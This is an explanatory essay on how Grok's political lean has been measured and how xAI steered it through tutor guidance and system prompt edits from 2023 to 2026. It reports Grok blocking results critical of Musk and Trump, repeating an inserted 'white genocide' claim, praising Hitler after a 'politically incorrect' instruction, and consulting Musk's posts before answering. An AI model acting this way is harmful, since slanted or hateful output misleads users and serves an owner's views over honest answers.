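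Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, tried to separate the causes of such shifts. They ran the test nearly 2,700 times on four small open models. Technical settings, such as how randomly the model chooses words, made little difference, but the wording of the request mattered a great deal, especially on the economic axis. They also fine-tuned the models on eight collections of text, half of them political and half neutral. Scores usually changed significantly, and the neutral text changed them about as often as the political text did. Kamal and colleagues remark that people do not move left or right after reading mathematical formulae, so it is doubtful the test measures the same thing in a model as in a person.

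A model's answers can also depend on who appears to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel tested six leading models in 2026, again without Grok, and all six leaned left by default. When the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican, five moved to the right of the compass's midpoint. When asked who was probably asking the questions in the default version, the models nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic. If Grok adjusted its answers in the same way in 2023, Rozado's tests recorded the answers it gave to an apparent researcher, and a subscriber who mentioned voting for Trump could have got different ones.

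### Direction and distance

Röttger and colleagues had compared the test to a spinning arrow. Rozado replied that the comparison was a poor fit because the results pointed the same way across repeated runs, models and tests. His scores varied little between repetitions, with a median variation of about 8%.

That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because Rozado drew a new opening and closing for every question, so the effects of different wordings largely averaged out within each run. Röttger and colleagues kept one wording through a whole test and then compared whole tests, which makes those effects visible. Both results can be correct, and together they imply that a score from a single wording can be off by several points but that averaging over many wordings makes it fairly stable.

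Rozado's critics support him, though, on the direction of the models' political lean. GPT-3.5 and Mistral both stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's score depends on the persona it is told to adopt, but still used the Political Compass Test, partly because Rozado had found the same lean across different tests.

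The agreement among Rozado's 11 tests is weaker evidence than agreement among 11 independent tests would be. All of them force a choice, and four come from IDRlabs, a website that also has a quiz on which Greek god you resemble, as Röttger and colleagues note. Methods that don't use a quiz provide better evidence. In the Manhattan Institute's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), Rozado compared chatbots' writing with the language of Republican and Democratic members of Congress, and examined their policy recommendations and their tone about politicians. Most chatbots leaned left by these measures too.

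Test results vary much more in how far left they place a model than in whether they place it on the left. *Revisiting the political biases of ChatGPT*, a 2023 retest, found ChatGPT almost neutral on one of the IDRlabs quizzes and 30% of the way to the left edge on the Political Compass Test. Rozado likewise found that other tests placed Grok less far left, which supports Musk's claim that the chart exaggerated. The chart was good evidence that Grok leaned left when made to choose an answer, and the larger study confirmed this. But it didn't reliably show that Grok was further left than ChatGPT, because changing a few economic answers or a verb in the request could have reversed their order.

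The compass was also a poor measure of the neutrality Musk had promised. Debevc and colleagues point out that the test has hardly changed since 2001 and that its centre does not necessarily match the average opinion of any present-day public. A model that answers at random will, on average, score zero on both axes, as will one whose extreme left-wing and right-wing answers cancel out. xAI could therefore have moved Grok to the middle of Rozado's chart by making its answers less consistent, and subscribers would still have found answers to complain about.

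## What xAI did to shift Grok's politics, and what later tests found

No public record shows what xAI changed after Musk promised "immediate action" in December 2023, and whatever it did had little visible effect at first. Oremus was still getting the disputed answers later that month, and Rozado's study of 24 chatbots, which continued into January 2024, also placed Grok left of centre. The evidence about xAI's methods dates from 2025.

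### Was the web to blame?

Musk had blamed the "woke nonsense" in Grok's training text. Rozado told Oremus that Grok and ChatGPT had probably learned from similar web text, so it was not very surprising that they gave similar answers. If web text is enough to produce the lean, a base model should show it before any fine-tuning. In his 2024 study, Rozado gave the same 11 tests to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. They scored close to the political centre, and their results were mostly indistinguishable from random answers.

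Rozado rightly calls this result inconclusive, although it appears to refute Musk. Base models are not trained to answer questions, so their replies often made no sense. Even when the prompt ended with a line such as "I select the answer:", 42% of their replies were unusable, compared with 11% for the finished chatbots. The automatic matching of replies to allowed answers also worked badly. Rozado agreed with it on only 56% of the 110 base-model replies he checked.

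Noise like this can hide a political lean, because random answers average out near zero. Suppose a model's consistent opinions would put it at −4 on the economic axis of the Political Compass Test, but three quarters of its recorded answers are random. Because the score is a sum, it would average about −1.

Pretraining could also cause a political lean that appears only after fine-tuning. A base model has learned to imitate everyone who writes online, whatever their politics. Fine-tuning teaches it to write like a helpful, careful assistant, and people who write that way online may express progressive opinions more often than conservative ones. If so, raters with no political aim would still produce a left-leaning chatbot. Rozado considers a version of this idea and concludes that his data can neither support nor reject it. He also warns against treating his results as evidence that companies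 introduced the politics on purpose, as Musk accused OpenAI of doing.

In his other experiment, which is more awkward for Musk, Rozado fine-tuned three copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. He trained the right-wing copy on about 32,000 passages from magazines such as National Review, writers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton, and right-leaning answers generated by GPT-3.5 itself. The passages totalled 6.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly the length of fifty or sixty books. He trained the left-wing copy on a similar amount of left-leaning material, and the third on material from a think tank that tries to reconcile left and right. The partisan copies moved right and left as intended, and the third ended up nearer the centre on average.

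GPT-3.5 already leaned left, so a modest amount of fine-tuning can evidently override a model's political lean, whatever its source. Musk's diagnosis might explain why Grok's answers started out progressive, but not why they stayed that way. However, Rozado measured only quiz scores and did not test whether the right-wing copy had become less accurate. Making a model recognisably partisan is also much easier than making it fair.

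Yulia Tsvetkov, a computer scientist who co-wrote a 2023 study of political leanings in language models, argues that nobody can "debias" a model. A developer who removes partisan text must decide which text is partisan, and one who rewards balanced answers must decide which positions those answers should include. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that neutrality has competing meanings, some of them incompatible. The promise to make Grok "politically neutral" was therefore less definite than it sounded.

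When Grok 3 came out in February 2025, many users still found it progressive, and often unflattering about Trump and Musk. Some commentators concluded that xAI had failed at its main purpose because it could not overcome what the model had absorbed from the internet. The opposing view was that changing the model's politics was so easy that xAI had probably not tried. On this account, Musk thought rivals had deliberately trained their models to be progressive, so he told xAI not to and expected that to be enough to produce an unwoke chatbot. This was a guess. It fits Rozado's fine-tuning experiment, but not the internal documents that came to light the same month.

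### What xAI asked of its tutors

Business Insider reviewed those documents and spoke to seven current and former employees. New AI tutors had to read a training document in which xAI warned them to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". In it, xAI defined wokeness as attention to important social issues, then called it "a breeding ground for bias". It wanted Grok to avoid topics such as racism, Islamophobia and climate activism unless a user raised them. Tutors rated answers against ten principles, including being unbiased and not moralising.

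In one of the worked examples, a user asks whether it is possible to be racist against white people. Grok answers yes, but adds that racism is often systemic and may affect marginalised groups differently. xAI marked this as a violation because the "however" undermined what should have been "a hard yes". In another example, Grok lists what the American government is doing about the border crisis. xAI marked that answer down for leaving out the government's critics, although it had faulted the answer on racism for including a second point of view.

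Both corrections would have pleased conservatives, but not every example favours conservative views. xAI praised an answer that said the "one-drop rule", which classed anyone with a single black ancestor as black, perpetuated discrimination. Its approved answer on whether misgendering is worse than nuclear war called misgendering "hurtful and disrespectful" before pointing out the difference in scale.

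In late 2024, xAI also started a project on "political neutrality". Its workers challenged Grok on subjects such as feminism and socialism and corrected the replies. xAI told them to watch for creeping political correctness, such as unprompted use of the term LGBTQ+, and to encourage openness to unproven ideas that others might dismiss as conspiracy theories. Four workers thought xAI's methods heavily favoured right-wing beliefs, and one described the aim as "the MAGA version of ChatGPT". Another, who had done similar work, called it "very normal".

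xAI was trying to shift Grok's politics by late 2024. It is still unclear whether it was already trying in December 2023, because Business Insider established that tutors were using the guidance in early 2025 but not when xAI wrote it.

### Edits to the system prompt

xAI also rewrote Grok's system prompt repeatedly in 2025. It publishes its prompts, for which Snoswell, in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, gives it credit.

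Some changes embarrassed xAI. In February, Grok blocked results that accused Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation, and its chief engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). In May, a staff member acting alone added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa, which Grok repeated in public until xAI disabled it. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes that episode and several later edits.

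Other edits followed Musk's complaints about particular answers. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. In the July prompts, xAI instructed Grok to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were "well substantiated". Grok then answered that since 2016 the left had been associated with more violent incidents. This answer suited Musk better, but it is compatible with the first, since one side can commit more attacks while the other kills more people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that, around the same time, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental".

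WBUR (2025) describes a more abrupt change. When asked to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his preoccupations.

Within days of the "politically incorrect" instruction, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Snoswell thinks the prompt's wording was probably a key factor. xAI apologised, withdrew the instruction and, PolitiFact reported, took Grok offline temporarily. But on 15 July xAI restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

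Some of Musk's influence may not have come through instructions. AFP reported in July 2025 that Grok looked up Musk's posts before answering some political questions. On the New York mayoral election, Grok wrote that measures proposed by the Democrat Zohran Mamdani "could conflict with Elon's vision". In AFP's own tests, Grok looked up Musk's posts only for certain questions. Snoswell suggests that training on posts from X might explain this behavior.

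### Two measurements from 2025

In a 2025 retest, Rozado gave four popular political quizzes to the latest chatbots, which still leaned left overall. Grok 3 was closer to the centre on average, most clearly when he combined the four results. He cautioned that quizzes are only one way to study a model's politics.

To measure the effect of the system prompt, The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Its reporters used xAI's programming interface and repeated the questions with the system prompts xAI had used at different times. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly social questions such as abortion and discrimination (quoted in FlowingData, 2025).

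Grok moved left even though xAI was pushing it right, which suggests that a system prompt gives only imprecise control over a model's politics. An instruction to be politically incorrect or to distrust the media doesn't specify a view on abortion, so that view presumably comes from the model's training.

This design isolates the effect of the prompt well, since the questions stay the same while the instructions change. It is less reliable as a record of what users saw, because if xAI had updated the underlying model since May, the May prompt might not reproduce the answers Grok gave then. The Times also tested Unprompted Grok, a business version without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini, according to The Decoder. Much of the slant on X therefore came from the prompt, and the tutors' work had apparently not yet made Grok's answers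 very different from its rivals', at least on these questions.

### Grok in 2026

In late February 2026, Musk announced that "Grok 4.20 is BASED". Miller (2026) reports in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* that Musk praised it as the only AI that didn't equivocate when asked whether America is on stolen land. Grok answered "No", ChatGPT and Claude concluded that it is, and Gemini called the matter complex. Musk also shared an exchange in which Grok answered "No" when asked whether Trump is racist, while its rivals declined to give a one-word answer. An xAI spokesperson called Grok "the only non-woke AI in existence".

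Musk, who had complained in 2023 that a political quiz lacked nuance, was now advertising one-word answers. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) quotes an xAI system prompt that allowed Grok to ignore a format that a user tried to force on a subjective political question. The screenshots show that Grok could now disagree with its rivals in the direction Musk wanted. But he and his supporters chose the examples, so independent tests are better evidence of how Grok usually answers.

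Khetan and Khetan tested eight models, including Grok 4.1, in 20 role-play scenarios on subjects such as the minimum wage and surveillance cameras. Each scenario had four stages, with growing pressure to take a side. Three AI judges rated the replies on a scale from −100 (fully conservative) to +100 (fully liberal). The other seven models averaged between about 25 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that the difference from zero was not statistically significant. Two other figures for Grok in the paper, −17.8 and −22.7, are further right.

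However, zero may be the wrong reference point. Khetan and Khetan showed the judges a deliberately balanced reply, and the judges gave it an average score of +15.5. Relative to that score, Grok was about 23 points to the right, and Meta's Llama, the most liberal model, was about 23 points to the left. One of the judges was Grok 4.1. Role-play also makes it hard to separate a model's own tendencies from those of the character it is playing.

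Before Sweden's September election, Bruinsma and colleagues tested six models, including Grok 4.3, on ordinary writing tasks. The models wrote 148,302 essays, social media posts and other texts about 107 policy proposals. Grok differed most from the others on migration, crime and gender. Yet the centre-left Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, including Grok, though no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) makes Grok sound more partisan than these results do.

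*AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports a much starker result from the American midterm elections. On 21 October 2026 the research group Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to recommend a candidate in 479 races, three times each, with web search on and an instruction not to hedge. Grok picked a major-party candidate 1,038 times, and 952 of those picks (92%) were Republicans. GPT picked the Democrat 97% of the time. Grok refused 375 of its 1,437 requests.

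Few ordinary users would have seen this preference, because both companies' chat apps refused the same question. When Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Search results may have contributed to the Republican picks, although listing the candidates could also explain the change. Grok 4.7 writes like OpenAI's models but favoured the opposite party, which complicates the idea that Grok took its politics from ChatGPT along with its phrasing.

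xAI's model also writes Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI offers as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's version read as though a more conservative author had written it. The same was true of only about half the Democrats. Koch and Posztos attribute the difference to the politicians' ideology, not their party: Grokipedia moved the most liberal politicians' biographies further left and the most conservative ones' further right.

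These tests measured different things, so their results do not show a trend in Grok's politics from left-libertarian in 2023 to Republican in 2026.

| Test | Version of Grok | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado, 2023–24 | Launch version | 11 political quizzes | Left of centre, like most chatbots |
| Rozado, 2025 | Grok 3 | 4 political quizzes | Nearer the centre than its rivals |
| New York Times, 2025 | Grok under successive prompts | 41 survey questions | Over half of answers moved right, about a third left |
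| Khetan and Khetan, 2026 | Grok 4.1 | 20 role-plays | The only one of eight models right of zero |
| Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026 | Grok 4.3 | Swedish writing tasks | Most distinct on migration, crime and gender |
| Convovo, 2026 | Grok 4.7 | Recommending candidates | Republican in 92% of major-party picks |

Rozado's quizzes measured Grok's political position, while the Times recorded which way its answers moved, and an answer can move right and still be on the left. A Swedish policy essay and an American voting recommendation have no common scale. Measuring a trend would require giving the same test to every version of Grok, each with its original system prompt.

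Most of these tests included other chatbots, which makes Grok's position relative to its rivals easier to compare. In 2023 Grok was one of many left-leaning chatbots. By 2026 it was to the right of the others in the role-plays and to the right of GPT in the voting test, but it was not clearly further right in the Swedish test. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) calls the evidence mixed because some evaluations still place Grok with the left-leaning majority.

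### Neutrality or a thumb on the scale

The argument for xAI starts from the political lean that Rozado found in nearly every chatbot. If web text and routine fine-tuning produce that lean unintentionally, a model left alone won't be neutral, and a company that wants balance has to correct it. Grok 3's position nearer the centre is roughly what a successful correction would look like. xAI also publishes its system prompts, which lets outsiders see some of how it steers Grok.

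Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, gave a different rationale. According to Business Insider, he told Wired that models should adapt to the user and lean slightly toward Trump "because he won the popular vote". Under that standard, a model's lean would change whenever a different party won the popular vote.

Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, gives the opposing view. Replying to Vice President JD Vance's warning that AI developers push their politics on users, Molloy says Musk is the one "who's been caught doing it". The 2025 edits support that charge. Musk objected to particular answers, xAI changed the instructions, and the new answers were closer to his opinions. To correct for bias, xAI would have needed a rule that also caught errors favouring the right, and nothing in these episodes suggests that it had one. Snoswell finds Musk more honest than his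 competitors, because anyone can trace Grok's behaviour to his public statements, but also more deceptive, because he claims objectivity while building in his own views.

xAI's prompt edits were also steering by the standard Musk had applied to OpenAI, and the evidence for them is stronger than his evidence against OpenAI because it includes xAI's own written instructions. It is less clear whether the tutor guidance was steering. A ban on moralising could make a chatbot fairer to everyone, but xAI told tutors to look out for only one side's faults.
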